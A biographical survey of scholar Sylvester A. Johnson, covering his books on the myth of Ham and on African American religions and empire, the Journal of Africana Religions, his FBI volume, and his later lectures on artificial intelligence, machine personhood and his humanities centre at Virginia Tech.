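# Sylvester A. Johnson: historian of religion and scholar of technology

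## Education, first posts and The Myth of Ham, to 2011

Sylvester A. Johnson is a historian of African American religions who later began studying artificial intelligence and the governance of technology. The American Council of Learned Societies lists him as Professor of Black Studies at Northwestern University in Illinois, and he signs the welcome message in the university's *About the Department* as chair of the Department of Black Studies.

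Johnson works in religious studies and Black Studies. Religious studies is the academic study of religions as human practices and institutions, unlike theology, which is done within a faith. Black Studies is the interdisciplinary study of Black life, history and thought.

### From chemistry to theology

Johnson took a bachelor's degree in chemistry and education at Florida A&M University, a historically Black university in Tallahassee, and then went to Union Theological Seminary in New York. Virginia Tech's faculty profile, *Sylvester Johnson*, lists an MPhil in systematic theology and an MA and a PhD in contemporary religious thought, all from Union. Systematic theology sets out the doctrines of a faith as a connected whole, usually from inside that faith. Johnson's first book instead treats what Christians wrote about the Bible as historical evidence about the people who wrote it.

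His first post took him back to Florida A&M. He spent several years there before moving to Indiana University in 2006, according to "Department welcomes new faculty", an unsigned article in the winter 2006–07 newsletter of Indiana's Department of Religious Studies. Around 2000, according to the Journal of Africana Religions, he spoke on a panel about the scholar C. Eric Lincoln with Edward Curtis, who later founded that journal with him, and Stephen Ray, who later reviewed his first book.

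### Noah's curse

In December 2004 Palgrave Macmillan published Johnson's *The Myth of Ham in Nineteenth-Century American Christianity*, with the subtitle *Race, Heathens, and the People of God*. The book has five chapters and 187 pages. The myth of Ham is the belief that Black people descend from Ham, a son of Noah in the book of Genesis. Americans used it to explain racial origins and often to justify slavery. Much of the dispute over the myth is about the details of the Genesis story, which is very short.

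In Genesis 9, after the flood, Noah plants a vineyard, drinks the wine and lies naked in his tent. Ham, the father of Canaan, sees him and tells his two brothers. Shem and Japheth walk in backwards with a garment and cover their father without looking. Noah wakes, learns what has happened and says, "Cursed be Canaan; a slave of slaves shall he be to his brothers." He then blesses Shem and Japheth.

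Noah, not God, pronounces the curse, and it falls on Canaan although Ham was the one who saw Noah naked. IHARE's *The Curse of Canaan*, a post on a New York history blog, stresses both points. Reed (2026), in *Why We Keep Getting the Curse of Canaan Wrong*, adds that Canaan does nothing in the story. David Goldenberg, a historian of the curse, observes in The Bible and Interpretation that skin colour plays no part in the story.

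Genesis 10, which scholars call the Table of Nations, then divides the peoples of the earth among Noah's sons. Ham's sons are Cush, Egypt, Put and Canaan. Cush is Nubia, south of Egypt, and scholars think Put was in Libya or farther down the African side of the Red Sea. So all the names except Canaan refer to places in Africa.

A reader can use this story to condemn Africans only by moving the curse from Canaan to Ham. David Whitford, whose history of that change was reviewed in *Books and Culture*, traces it to late medieval and early modern writers who made up stories about ancient peoples. He argues that before Annius of Viterbo published his *Commentaries* in 1498, Christian interpreters had at most linked Ham's descendants with serfdom in general. The altered version lasted into the twentieth century. Goldenberg quotes Fidel Castro recalling being taught as a boy that Noah had condemned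 a son to be black.

American readers also used Genesis to explain where peoples came from, which had no necessary connection with slavery. In *The Bible and Race in America*, a graduate seminar syllabus, Johnson (2006) describes the colonial difficulty of making sense of ethnic histories by "using the Bible as a world history book". If the flood drowned everyone outside the ark, every living people descends from one of Noah's sons, Shem, Ham or Japheth, so explaining a people's origins meant deciding which son they came from. Some writers identified Native Americans as the lost tribes of Israel, and others as another branch of Noah's family. Writers usually traced Black people's ancestry to Ham.

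### What the book argues

Historians before Johnson had studied the myth of Ham mainly as a defence of slavery, with good reason. *Original Dishonor*, an essay on the southern use of Noah's curse, treats the curse as the religious argument for slavery that antebellum southerners used most often. But Virginia Tech's summary of Johnson's book, *The Myth of Ham in Nineteenth-Century American Christianity* (2004), overstates the point by saying that earlier studies dealt only with proslavery argument. Johnson himself described Stephen Haynes's *Noah's Curse* (2002) to students as dealing with race as well as slavery, and in 1997 Benjamin Braude had written about the sons of Noah and ethnic identity in medieval and early modern times. Johnson's originality lies more in whom he studied and what purpose he thought the myth served.

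Johnson argues that the Noah story mattered enormously for "claims about racial origins, even more so than about the moral status of slavery". The dates support him, because a biblical warrant for slavery lost most of its use when the United States abolished slavery in 1865. Yet in 1898 Benjamin Tanner, a bishop of the African Methodist Episcopal Church, was still replying to other clergymen with a work entitled *The Descent of the Negro*. Johnson notes in the syllabus that slavery had stopped mattering theologically by the end of the century, while Americans kept looking for their own race in the Bible.

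Many of those readers were Black, and the book centres on them. The rival theories of the time help explain why Black Christians accepted an ancestor whom slaveholders used against them. Josiah Nott and George Gliddon's *Types of Mankind* (1854) argued that the races had separate origins. Other writers held that God had created lesser human beings before Adam. In 1900, as Reed recounts, Charles Carroll rejected Noah's curse as unworthy of a just God, but claimed instead that Black people were beasts, not humans, and that white people had a right to rule them. Descent from Ham contradicted all these theories, because it made Black people descendants of Noah and Adam, and so related to everyone else. It also connected Black Americans to Egypt and Cush, which gave them a place in the only ancient history that most of their neighbours took seriously.

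A Black Christian who claimed descent from Ham entered sacred history among the heathen, the Christian term for people who do not worship the God of the Bible. In the Old Testament, many of Israel's enemies descend from Ham. Egypt enslaves the Israelites, and the Canaanites worship other gods and lose their land. White Americans had cast themselves as Israel. Johnson assigned his students Abiel Abbot's 1799 work on the *Traits of Resemblance* between the people of the United States and the ancient Israelites. He writes that African Americans fought their way into the canon "even at the cost of demeaning Africa as evil".

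Virginia Tech calls it ironic that Black Christians, by appealing to Ham as the ancestor of their race, reinforced the idea that the race was illegitimate, meaning outside the people of God. Because they also counted themselves among God's people, this created a conflict within their own identity. Judith Weisenfeld, a historian of African American religion, highlighted their dual identity as people of God and children of Ham when she endorsed Johnson's book for its publisher.

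### Pennington's genealogy of the heathen

Johnson discusses James W. C. Pennington, a Black Congregational minister in Hartford, Connecticut, who had studied at Yale. Pennington's *A Text Book of the Origin and History* (1841) scornfully attacks the proslavery reading. He writes that ministers of the gospel have turned a piece of God's word into "a commission to shed the innocent blood of his creatures". He repeats their argument that Noah, by cursing his grandson Canaan, made the black man a slave and the white man a slaveholder, and replies, "Astounding!" He then asks why anyone calls Nero a tyrant, and sarcastically suggests that perhaps the meaning of Nero's name gave him the right to stand on the necks of the Roman people.

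The sarcasm rests on an argument from the biblical text. Noah cursed Canaan, not Ham or Ham's son Cush, and Africans are not Canaanites, so neither God nor Noah ever cursed Africans. According to IHARE, Jeremy Schipper, a biblical scholar at the University of Toronto, considers this the earliest known argument that Africans share in a divine blessing on Ham.

Pennington's argument works well as a reply to slaveholders, but it depends on the myth of Ham rather than questioning it. He can show that Africans are not Canaan's children only by giving them a different place in Ham's family, and he then has to account for that family's history. Johnson calls the *Text Book* "a veritable genealogy of the heathen" and finds that it casts Africans as "primal creators of polytheism and moral decadence". Pennington's account replaces the curse with a religious fault for which the Africans' own forefathers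 were responsible.

A defender of Pennington could answer that almost any Protestant minister in 1841, whatever his race, thought polytheism a sin, and that Pennington was only applying ordinary doctrine to the ancient world. This is fair to his motives, but it weakens Johnson's argument less, because that argument concerns the doctrine's effect on people who had just named the idolaters as their own ancestors.

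### Award, reviews and later scholarship

The American Academy of Religion gave *The Myth of Ham* its Best First Book award in the History of Religions in 2005, according to *Sylvester Johnson*, a conference biography from Brandeis University. The current rules limit the award to single-author first books published in the previous calendar year. The academy renamed the award in November 2025, according to its *Best First Book in Religious Studies*.

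In 2006 the journal *Conversations in Religion and Theology* published a review by Stephen Ray, then at the Lutheran Theological Seminary in Philadelphia, together with Johnson's response. The exchange, Ray and Johnson's *The Myth of Ham in Nineteenth-Century American Christianity* (2006), ran to eight pages, a generous length for a first book. Ray already knew something of Johnson from the panel on Lincoln about six years earlier. *Nova Religio* later published a shorter review, Annus's *The Myth of Ham in Nineteenth-Century American Christianity* (2009).

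Schipper has engaged with the book more closely in his article "The Blessing of Ham", which IHARE summarises. The article starts from Johnson's thesis and returns to four of the Black authors in the book: Pennington, Alexander Crummell, Tanner and George Washington Williams. In the summary, Johnson's thesis is that Americans used the myth to explain racial origins rather than to justify or condemn slavery. Johnson's own wording is milder, since "even more so" allows that the myth was also used in arguments about slavery. David Brakke, who chaired religious studies at Indiana University, likewise listed the justification of slavery among the book's subjects when he described it to alumni in *From "American religions" to "religion in the Americas"* (2007).

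Schipper complains that Johnson did not look closely at how these authors connected the curse in Genesis 9 with the spread of peoples in Genesis 10. When Schipper does so himself, he finds a more hopeful reading of Ham. Genesis 9 opens with God blessing Noah and his sons, including Ham, and the curse comes later. Crummell, an Episcopal priest with a Cambridge degree, argued in 1850 that a human curse cannot override a divine blessing. Tanner argued in an 1869 pamphlet that Ham was innocent. Because the Bible sometimes uses "son" to mean "grandson", he reasoned, the youngest son who offended Noah must have been Canaan. Williams, in his *History of the Negro Race in America* (1882), dismissed the curse as the "bitter expression of a drunken and humiliated parent". Schipper concludes that all four saw the peopling of Africa after the flood as the fulfilment of God's blessing.

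This weakens part of Johnson's argument. If the writers he discusses believed that God had blessed Ham, then claiming Ham as an ancestor did not always mean conceding that God had passed Africans over. The charge of heathenism is harder to rebut, because a people could receive the blessing of Genesis 9 and still, in a Christian's eyes, later invent idols. Pennington appears to have believed that both had happened. All four men also had formal theological training, so their printed works are an uncertain guide to what ordinary Black churchgoers thought of Ham, which is a caution for Johnson as much as for Schipper.

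Biblical scholars can write about the curse itself without using Johnson's book. Reed surveys many interpretations but does not cite Johnson, relying on Haynes, Goldenberg and Whitford for the history of the racist ones. Reed is asking a different question: why interpreters so seldom allow that Noah's curse was simply unjust. One exception Reed found is still relevant to Johnson's subject. In 1859 a contributor to *The Anglo-African Magazine*, signing as S. S. N., wrote that Noah had no right after a drinking bout to curse anything except the wine. An opponent of slavery could therefore attack Noah's authority outright instead of arguing over his genealogy, though Reed finds that few abolitionists did.

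### Indiana, 2006 to 2011

Johnson joined Indiana University Bloomington in the autumn of 2006, one of six newcomers to its Department of Religious Studies and one of three who worked on American religious history. Retirements had left the department with nobody in that field. Accounts of his rank conflict. The Journal of Africana Religions reported some years later that Indiana appointed him associate professor in 2006, but a Brandeis University biography from his time at Indiana lists him as assistant professor. The Brandeis biography is better evidence for his early years there because it dates from them. A promotion at Indiana would reconcile the two accounts and fit IxTheo's library record, *Johnson, Sylvester A. 1972-*, which lists him as an associate professor at Northwestern by 2012.

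The seminar he designed in 2006 grew out of the book. Students read defenders of slavery alongside Haynes one week, and Pennington, Tanner and the Black Episcopal clergyman James Theodore Holly alongside *The Myth of Ham* the next. In later weeks they asked the same questions about the Book of Mormon, the Hebrew Israelites, who hold that Black Americans descend from biblical Israel, and a white supremacist movement that also claims to be the chosen people. The Center for the Study of Religion and American Culture in Indianapolis, which had made Johnson a fellow of its Young Scholars programme, published the syllabus for other teachers to use.

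He continued to research the subjects named in the book's subtitle. According to the newsletter article that announced his arrival in 2006, he was working on a history of the idea of the "heathen" in America from the colonial era to the nineteenth century. Brakke wrote a year later that Johnson was especially interested in the notion of Americans as a chosen people. ACLS now lists no book on the heathen among his titles. He worked with Curtis, who had taken a post in Indianapolis in 2005, on *The New Black Gods*, a volume about Arthur Huff Fauset and the study of African American religions. Around 2011, he and Curtis began to plan a journal.

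## Northwestern, a new journal and a history of Black religion and empire, 2011 to 2017

Johnson and Curtis both still taught in Indiana when they decided to found the Journal of Africana Religions, on religion in Africa and among people of African descent elsewhere. According to the journal's website, they may have had the idea at WonderLab, a science museum in Bloomington. They asked thirty-five scholars for advice. About half were women, and the group included historians, anthropologists and sociologists who between them studied Africa, Europe, the Caribbean and the United States. With their help, Johnson and Curtis wrote a proposal, won sponsorship from the Association for the Study of the Worldwide African Diaspora and signed a contract with Penn State University Press.

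Johnson then moved to Northwestern, which became the journal's first editorial office. In their *Editors' Note* (2013), Curtis and Johnson thank Northwestern's Department of African American Studies, its college of arts and sciences and Curtis's school in Indianapolis for financial support. They also committed money from their own research budgets for the first five years and advertised the journal with T-shirts and pens. The first issue came out in 2013, with articles by seven editorial board members. The editors had asked them to write about what the new field implied for scholarship in whatever way they liked.

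### Africana religions as a field

Africana religions are the religions of Africa and of African-descended people worldwide, studied as one connected field. In *What (and When and Where) are Africana Religions*, Cressler (2013), then a doctoral candidate working on Black Catholics in Chicago, wrote that historians of American religion had mostly stopped at the borders of the United States. Historians of African American religion, he added, had until recently written mainly about Christianity and "the Black Church". His example is a magazine about Black worship that the National Office of Black Catholics started in 1971. For the first issue, the office interviewed one Tanzanian and two Nigerian priests. Historians who stop at the national border will struggle to explain why African Americans asked Africans how to be Black and Catholic, and those who study only Black Protestant churches may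 never come across the question.

Curtis's university announced the journal as the only refereed one in the world devoted to the religions of African-descended people "in global perspective", in a notice that Patheos reposted as *IUPUI Professor Edward E. Curtis Co-Founds Journal of Africana Religions*. Johnson's author biography on Cambridge University Press's blog more narrowly calls it the only such journal in English. Both claims come from institutions with an interest in the journal, but both present its combination of Africa and the whole African diaspora as new.

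The editors left "Africana" and "religion" undefined, expecting contributors to define and argue over both words, and the contributors did so at once. In March 2013 scholars met at Northwestern for a two-day symposium on what, where and when Africana religions are. Some wanted the term to cover every religion that people of African descent practise, while others reserved it for communities that deliberately connect themselves with Africa, as a place or as an idea. Paul Christopher Johnson, of the University of Michigan, made the choice harder by pointing to white Portuguese people who practise Candomblé, an African-derived Brazilian religion, and to Afro-Brazilians who are Pentecostals. A definition based on ancestry includes the Pentecostals but leaves out the Portuguese, while one based on the origin of the rituals does the reverse.

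Kathryn Lofton, a historian of religion at Yale, raised a moral difficulty. The African diaspora exists because of genocide, forced migration and the sale of human beings, and scholars who group its religions together risk confining people in a category they did not choose. Sylvester Johnson acknowledged the danger but thought scholars should continue, as rigorously as they could. He added that in studying Africana religions they might find that "territory is already map", meaning that scholars help to create the idea of Africa they study. His reply is more a concession to Lofton than an answer, but it gives scholars a reason to examine their own part in making the category. Cressler reports that most of the panel thought the argument itself had shown that the term was useful.

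The journal published the proceedings in 2014, and Curtis and Johnson introduced them in *Theorizing Africana Religions* (2014). In 2015 they became editors of a book series with the same publisher, Penn State University Press. The *Africana Religions Book Series* (2015) invited work on Christianity, Islam and the worship of the Orisha, the deities of the Yoruba people of West Africa, and stressed connections across national and regional boundaries. Johnson told The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education that he wanted books for the classroom as well as specialist monographs. Curtis and Johnson applied the same cross-border approach to the United States in a 2019 article, *The Transnational and Diasporic Future of African American Religions*.

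At Northwestern, Johnson held a joint appointment in African American Studies and Religious Studies. He directed the Center for African American History, where he managed the budget, convened the board and organised lectures and research meetings. He also led an early artificial intelligence project. According to Virginia Tech's faculty profile, Northwestern promoted him to full professor in both departments before he left. The promotion probably came near the end of his time there, because his publisher still called him an associate professor in 2017.

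### Colonialism at home

Cambridge University Press published Johnson's second book, *African American Religions, 1500–2000*, in 2015. In it he examines what happened to Black religion where it met empire, and he warns readers that the book is not a general survey, despite its title. He begins in 1441, with the growth of trade between Europeans and West Africans. Albert Raboteau's *Slave Religion* (1978), the standard history of its subject, begins at the same point. But Raboteau wrote about slavery, and Johnson thinks historians have studied African Americans as victims of slavery without recognising that they were also a colonised people.

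He defines colonialism as "the political order that dominating polities administer over subjugated peoples". The subordination may be military, economic, political or psychological. Johnson rejects the belief that colonialism happens only overseas, which he calls the "saltwater fallacy". The United States, for example, has more than 300 Native American reservations inside its own borders. Colonial rule over a people living within the ruling state's territory is called internal colonialism, and Johnson counts African Americans among the peoples subject to it.

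Johnson in turn uses colonialism to explain race. In his account, races form only under colonial rule, though colonial rule does not always produce them. A government creates a race when it treats a population as outside the political community and rules it on different terms, whether or not it uses skin colour to mark that population off. Johnson therefore writes that race is politics, not the meanings people attach to physical appearance. He takes part of this from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who described racism as something states do. Foucault ignored Europe's overseas colonies, but Johnson sees one advantage in the omission, because it kept Foucault from treating physical appearance as the explanation.

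The weakest step in this argument is the one from oppression to colonialism. Johnson's definition of colonialism requires one people to control another, and many Americans would reply that Black Americans always belonged to the American people and suffered because the country denied them their rights. Johnson calls this the liberal integrationist view. The law before the Civil War supports his argument, since the Supreme Court ruled in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* in 1857 that Black Americans could not be citizens. For the period after 1868, when the Fourteenth Amendment made them citizens, he has to argue that legal citizenship concealed continued rule by another people. He bases this on the failure of Reconstruction, the attempt after the war to build a multiracial democracy in the South.

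The definition also affects how Johnson writes about freedom. He wants to explain why the same people built America's free institutions and its empire, often at the same time. Americans usually treat slavery and conquest as betrayals of their democratic ideals, but he thinks calling the founders hypocrites doesn't explain this. Following the sociologist Orlando Patterson, he distinguishes the myth of freedom, which inspires loyalty, from the institution of freedom, which particular people set up and which has a history, as slavery does. Treating freedom as an institution lets a historian ask whom it harmed.

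### Commerce, the Kongo and the corporation

The story starts with African states that were strong enough to trade with Europeans on their own terms. In Johnson's account, Africans and Europeans exchanged religious ideas and practices as they traded in the Kongo kingdom in West Central Africa and in Elmina and Cape Coast, two towns in what is now Ghana. *The Black Coptic Church*, in Church Life Journal, quotes a passage in which he compares the effect of West Africa's gold trade, once it became global, to an earthquake.

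Europeans on the coast called an object a "fetish" when they thought Africans were wrong to believe it had power. Johnson sees this as a dispute about the nature of matter, including what a thing can do. European scholars carried the coastal traders' judgement into the early study of religion, so he treats that study as part of the colonial enterprise. This extends the argument of *The Myth of Ham*, because Johnson now looks for the origins of the idea of the heathen in trade and government as well as in the Bible.

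Johnson then argues that early corporations helped to make democratic freedom a form of Christian government by settlers. English colonies such as Massachusetts began as chartered companies whose members chose their own officers. Enslaved Africans lived under settler government but had no share in it. In New Spain, the Spanish territory centred on Mexico, the Inquisition by contrast claimed authority over enslaved Christians. Some of them used this church court, which punished religious offences, to interfere with their owners' control. Johnson uses the case to show that even a system of Christian domination could give enslaved people specific liberties that they had reason to seek.

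### Liberia

Johnson's most important example is Liberia, the West African republic that Black Americans settled in the nineteenth century. In the book's fourth chapter, *Stateless Bodies, African Missions, and the Black Christian Settler Colony*, he applies the term "settler colonialism" to these African Americans, who were escaping white rule. Historians usually apply the term to Europeans who settled permanently and governed the land's existing inhabitants.

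He begins with the American Revolution. Britain promised freedom to enslaved people who served its army, and many joined. When the rebels won, Britain's Black allies needed somewhere to live, which led to Black settlement first in Nova Scotia and then in Sierra Leone. In the new United States, the victors had established what Johnson calls a racial state, one that organises its political membership and government by race. Free Black people there had no secure place as citizens.

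Liberia was founded through an alliance of white and Black Americans with incompatible aims. Some white Americans supported Black emigration because they wanted only white citizens in the United States. In 1816 they founded the American Colonization Society, which began settling Black Americans on the West African coast in the early 1820s. Many free Black people distrusted the society, but some accepted passage because they wanted to govern themselves, and in 1847 the settlers declared Liberia an independent republic. They had their own elections, offices and churches, and they claimed authority over the Africans who already lived there. Christianity Today's *The Unmaking of Liberia* (2005) notes that indigenous peoples had frustrated the aims of the earlier generations of settlers.

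Earlier historians had usually called all this "emigrationism" or "Negro colonization". Johnson grants that the people involved used such words themselves, but objects that the vocabulary hides Liberia's resemblance to other democracies that settlers founded, including the United States. He goes further and argues that democratic freedom became real for the settlers because their democracy was "a colonial project of racial governance", with Christianity at its centre.

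Johnson defines race politically rather than by physical appearance, so the word "racial" can apply to Liberia even though both the rulers and the ruled were Black. The settlers divided the population into a civilised Christian people who governed and a heathen one whom they governed. A sceptic could say that religion, culture or class describes this division just as well, and that Johnson has stretched the word "race" to fit. Johnson would have to reply that the settlers' government worked in the same way as the white one they had left, and Liberia offers considerable evidence for that.

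The word "because" is harder to defend. The settlers plainly enjoyed freedom in a state that subjugated others, but that doesn't show that their freedom depended on the subjugation. They escaped American law by leaving, and one could regard their rule over Africans as a further wrong that contributed nothing to their liberty. Johnson's account suggests an answer. The settlers wanted to govern themselves, which required territory, and other people already lived on the territory available. That explains Liberia better than it explains freedom in general. In Haiti, enslaved people won their freedom by overthrowing a colonial power, although Johnson's claim is about democratic freedom, and Haiti's early rulers did not govern democratically.

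Johnson continued to work on the question in "A Colony Called Freedom", his chapter on Black Christian settlers for a 2022 volume that he edited with Tisa Wenger (Virginia Tech, *Sylvester Johnson Co-Edited 'Religion and US Empire'*, 2023).

### Soldiers, Garveyites and the FBI

Few African Americans emigrated, so Johnson also examines what happened to hopes of self-government among those who stayed. He argues that between the 1850s and the 1890s, the collapse of Reconstruction confirmed that the United States was a white racial state, yet American military expansion also won Black loyalty to it. Black men could serve the country as soldiers even while it denied them equal membership at home. Johnson sees this service as a second way Black Americans sought freedom by taking part in empire.

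For the twentieth century, Johnson turns to Black movements that opposed colonial rule. Marcus Garvey's Universal Negro Improvement Association organised people of African descent across the world, and Johnson emphasises its theology as well as its politics. He credits it with preparing the way for what he calls Black ethnic religions, including the Moorish Science Temple of America and the Nation of Islam, both Muslim movements that offered African Americans a new account of who they were as a people. Garvey opposed empire but was still willing to work with a settler state. He tried to negotiate trade and some Black American emigration with the leaders of Liberia, the country Johnson uses to show what Black settlers did to other Africans.

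The Federal Bureau of Investigation treated such movements as internal enemies. According to Johnson, the bureau combined national security with a military way of thinking about domestic opponents, and its agents came to see Black activism in the United States as one of many revolts against Western colonialism. During the Cold War, politicians added religion to the conflict by speaking of a "Christian America" at war with godless communism. Johnson argues that by the end of the century Americans could easily understand the conflict as a struggle between a Western Christian society and outsiders of another race and faith. In his conclusion, he traces the treatment of Muslims as a race in the United States back to the FBI's repression of African American Muslims.

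### What reviewers made of it

*Choice*, the review magazine for academic libraries, named the book an Outstanding Academic Title for 2016. Cambridge University Press quotes four journal reviews on its page for Johnson (2015). Julius Bailey, in *The American Historical Review*, found Johnson's global framework persuasive. Lucia Hulsether, in *Religious Studies Review*, called the book ambitious but also placed it within a century of scholarship on the terror behind American freedom. This suggests that Johnson's originality lies more in bringing that argument to religious history than in the argument itself. Publishers choose quotations that help sell a book, so these extracts are poor evidence of what reviewers doubted.

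*Teaching Sylvester Johnson's African American Religions, 1500-2000* (Park, 2016) is more useful because it describes both what convinced the historian Benjamin Park and what went wrong when he set the book for a master's seminar. Park had already consulted the book for his own research on colonisation in the early republic, and he found Johnson's case about Black colonisers convincing. He revised his undergraduate lecture on slavery and the American founding after reading Johnson on the deliberate construction of white freedom. He especially admired the comparisons between people who accepted colonisation and people who refused it, such as Martin Delany and Frederick Douglass.

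Park's students, though, arrived at the seminar baffled. Park found the prose so dense that reading the opening and close of each chapter gave him no guide to the rest, and he doubted that he would assign the book again. Floyd-Thomas, reviewing it for *Black Theology*, praised its "great clarity". The difference may be due to readership, since most of Park's students were preparing for careers outside universities. Johnson had partly anticipated the complaint, writing in the introduction that some of his arguments, including the one about race, take many pages of narrative to establish.

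Park and his class also noticed how often the book leaves religion aside. Johnson moves from commerce to government and from migration to surveillance, sometimes without connecting them to anything most readers would call African American religion. The students made more sense of the book once they saw that Johnson was using religion to explain colonialism rather than the reverse. That is a fair description of the plan he announces, but a reader can still learn more about why Christianity mattered to the government of Liberia than about what the settlers believed or how they prayed.

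### *The FBI and Religion*

Johnson expanded on the last part of his own book in *The FBI and Religion* (2017), a collection of fifteen essays that he edited with Steven Weitzman, a scholar of Jewish studies at the University of Pennsylvania. The essays cover the bureau's dealings with Catholics, Jews, Mormons and Protestant clergy, as well as with Black churches and Muslims, from the First World War to the years after the September 11 attacks. Readers can therefore compare the cases in Johnson's book with the bureau's treatment of mostly white groups.

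Johnson wrote two of the chapters, one on the Moorish Science Temple between 1926 and 1960 and one on Martin Luther King Jr. In the second, he concludes that the FBI's treatment of King was part of a wider system of state racism. Many accounts of the campaign against King concentrate on the hostility of J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, but Johnson asks how Hoover's personality could explain the repression that other police forces carried out across the country. This is a good argument against blaming Hoover alone, though it doesn't rule out that he made the FBI's campaign more obsessive than another director would have.

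Weitzman put more emphasis on war when he discussed the collection in Government Executive's *How the FBI Is Hobbled by Religious Illiteracy* (2017). He said war connected the Moorish Science Temple's experience with that of Muslims today, because it tends to make the bureau more intrusive towards religious communities. He also recalled that during the Cold War officials suspected King's movement of being a dupe of communism. War helps to explain the timing of increased surveillance, but Johnson's account of race is also useful for understanding why it fell so heavily on Black movements. The essays on white churches show that FBI suspicion did not always depend on race.

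Michael Yandell, a doctoral student in theology who reviewed the collection for Reading Religion, thought that race was as important in it as the two subjects in its title. He calculated that only about forty-five of its 290 pages deal directly with the period after 2001, although its subtitle is *Faith and National Security Before and After 9/11*. He saw the real turning point as 1993, when a federal siege near Waco, Texas, ended in the deaths of many members of a religious group, the Branch Davidians. Scholars of religion and the FBI had begun to talk to each other after Waco, but the 2001 attacks interrupted those conversations.

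The editors hoped that the FBI would read the book, and they end by urging scholars and the bureau to keep talking, with more awareness of the risks. Johnson's share in this position is striking because two years earlier he had described the FBI as an instrument of internal colonialism. Scholars could help by teaching the bureau's agents if they misjudged religious groups out of ignorance, but Johnson argues in his chapter on King that the bureau was protecting a racial order, and in that case better knowledge of Black religion might only have made its agents more effective.

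## The turn to technology and the Virginia Tech years, 2014 to 2024

Johnson was still finishing *African American Religions* when he began working with machine learning. According to the Virginia Tech provost's office, he led a team of twenty humanists and technologists at Northwestern from 2014 to 2017. They built a proof of concept for a system to help scholars study a collection of early English texts.

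### Finding names in early English

One of the system's two techniques was named-entity recognition, which finds and labels names of people, places and organisations in text. In the sentence "John Smith sailed from London to Virginia for the Virginia Company", a program might label John Smith as a person, London and the first "Virginia" as places, and the Virginia Company as an organisation. The program has to use the surrounding words, because a list of known names would not show whether "Virginia" is a place or part of the company's name. SCDS, which runs workshops on the technique, suggests using it to pick out names for close reading or to produce lists that a researcher can count and compare.

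A program trained on modern text is much worse at this in Early Modern English, as *Bootstrapping Labeled Training Data for Named Entity Recognition* found with a collection of letters. The second technique, topic modelling, finds words that tend to occur in the same documents. It might group "idol", "temple" and "sacrifice", and a scholar would then have to decide what the group meant. Both techniques suited Johnson's interests at the time, since he was also preparing a digital edition of an early English history of the world's religions.

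Johnson says the project changed what he wanted to study. In Virginia Tech's *Sylvester Johnson leads exploration at the intersection of technologies and humanities*, he recalls wondering whether a machine could read a humanities text and discuss it with researchers, and whether that would mean thinking and reasoning were "not unique to biological humans."

Johnson's own system could not settle whether machines can think, because labelling names and grouping words takes far less than discussing a book. When Virginia Tech calls the proof of concept successful, it means that the system could assist a scholar. It has since become ordinary for people to discuss texts with chatbots, but whether such a conversation is evidence of thought is still a philosophical question. Johnson spent much of the next decade on a political version of that question.

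### Who will count as human

In March 2015 Johnson moderated a panel at Northwestern called "Will Intelligent Machines Become Human?", with a scholar of digital media and an engineer who had taught a course based on IBM's Watson system. In the university's announcement, he foresaw a "massive, impending disruption for human society" that could be good or catastrophic, and wondered whether intelligent weapons would outsmart and kill people (Northwestern University, 2015).

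Johnson had narrowed the subject by the time he gave his lecture "Of Machines and Men". The Chicago Humanities Festival's *Of Machines and Men* contrasts his approach with the warnings of the *Terminator* films and the physicist Stephen Hawking about a "rise of the machines". Johnson used his interviews with developers to examine actual relationships between people and machines. He wanted to know what human subjectivity, the experience of being a thinking and feeling person, looks like once computers begin to outperform people, and what this implies for public policy.

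Virginia Tech's archive dates the lecture to 2016, but Johnson may have given it at the festival's day at Northwestern on 24 October 2015, which is listed in BroadwayWorld's *Chicago Humanities Festival Sets Complete Schedule for 26th Fall Season, CITIZENS* (2015). He reused some of the material in a keynote at Virginia Tech, *The University and Our Human Future* (2017), whose listed subjects include escalating inequality and political agency.

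In a short public talk, *Will intelligent machines become human?* (2019), Johnson asked who would count as human and how society would protect the human status of people who are increasingly part machine. He then discussed Amazon's Alexa, a household device that people talk to much as they talk to one another.

He developed the argument in a 2021 lecture at Lafayette College in Pennsylvania, which Katsipoutis-Varkanis (2021) reported. He began with the European traders who accused Africans of confusing objects with persons, a charge he had examined in his history of Black religion and empire. Over four centuries, he said, Europeans used this theory of "fetishism" to justify slavery, claiming that Africans were too intellectually inferior to understand what an object was. He said the old dispute was returning "with a vengeance" now that engineers were making objects that talked and appeared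 to reason.

Johnson's main example was Claudia Mitchell, who lost an arm in a motorcycle accident and received a bionic one that she controls with her brain and that gives her back a sense of touch. If Mitchell is fully human, he argued, then "at some level" people must accept that machines can take part in human subjectivity. But this does not show that a machine on its own has any experience. Mitchell's arm takes part in her experience because it belongs to her, just as a kidney takes part in a person's life without being a person itself.

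Johnson called the question of whether machines will become human "ultimately a political one". He said it would be decided by money, political power or accountability to the most vulnerable. Saudi Arabia had provided a good example in 2017, when it granted citizenship to a robot named Sophia. This was a publicity stunt, but the country denies citizenship to many of the people who live and work there. Johnson had already argued that governments create races by placing people outside the political community. Governments with that power can also admit a machine.

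Politics can settle a robot's legal status, but not whether the robot feels anything. Johnson took up that second question in a February 2023 lecture, which Holy Cross announced as *Can Robots Feel Pain?*. He applied to machines the account of the soul given by Ibn Rushd (Averroës), the twelfth-century Islamic philosopher. On Johnson's reading, Ibn Rushd would allow that a tree senses light and grows towards it, but not that it feels love or happiness. Similarly, a robot that pulls its hand away from a flame has sensed heat, but one would need some further reason to believe that it felt pain.

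### A humanities centre at Virginia Tech

Virginia Tech, a large public university in Blacksburg, Virginia, is best known for engineering and science. In January 2017 Virginia Tech (2017) named Johnson as one of three finalists to found a humanities centre, along with Jay Rubenstein, a medieval historian, and Gary Taylor, lead editor of *The New Oxford Shakespeare*. The university described Johnson as a scholar of religion, race and colonialism. When Virginia Tech (2017) announced his appointment in June, it described him as a scholar "exploring humanity in the age of intelligent machines". All his books were still about religion and race, so the new description reflected what the university was hiring him to do more than what he had published.

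Johnson started at Virginia Tech on 1 July 2017 as a professor in the Department of Religion and Culture, director of the Center for Humanities, and assistant vice provost for the humanities, a post in the university's central administration. The centre was based in the College of Liberal Arts and Human Sciences but was meant to promote the humanities across campus. As its director, he was to oversee faculty fellowships, grants to departments, and lectures and other events, and to lead the college's part in digital publishing and digital humanities projects.

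The university formally approved the centre in May 2018 and celebrated its launch on 31 August. In Virginia Tech's *Center for Humanities to celebrate its official launch* (2018), Johnson said that digital technology had put at stake "literally what it means to be human". He also rejected the idea that the humanities' best days were past. Universities had worried for decades that technology would make the humanities irrelevant, but he thought it was making their largest questions urgent.

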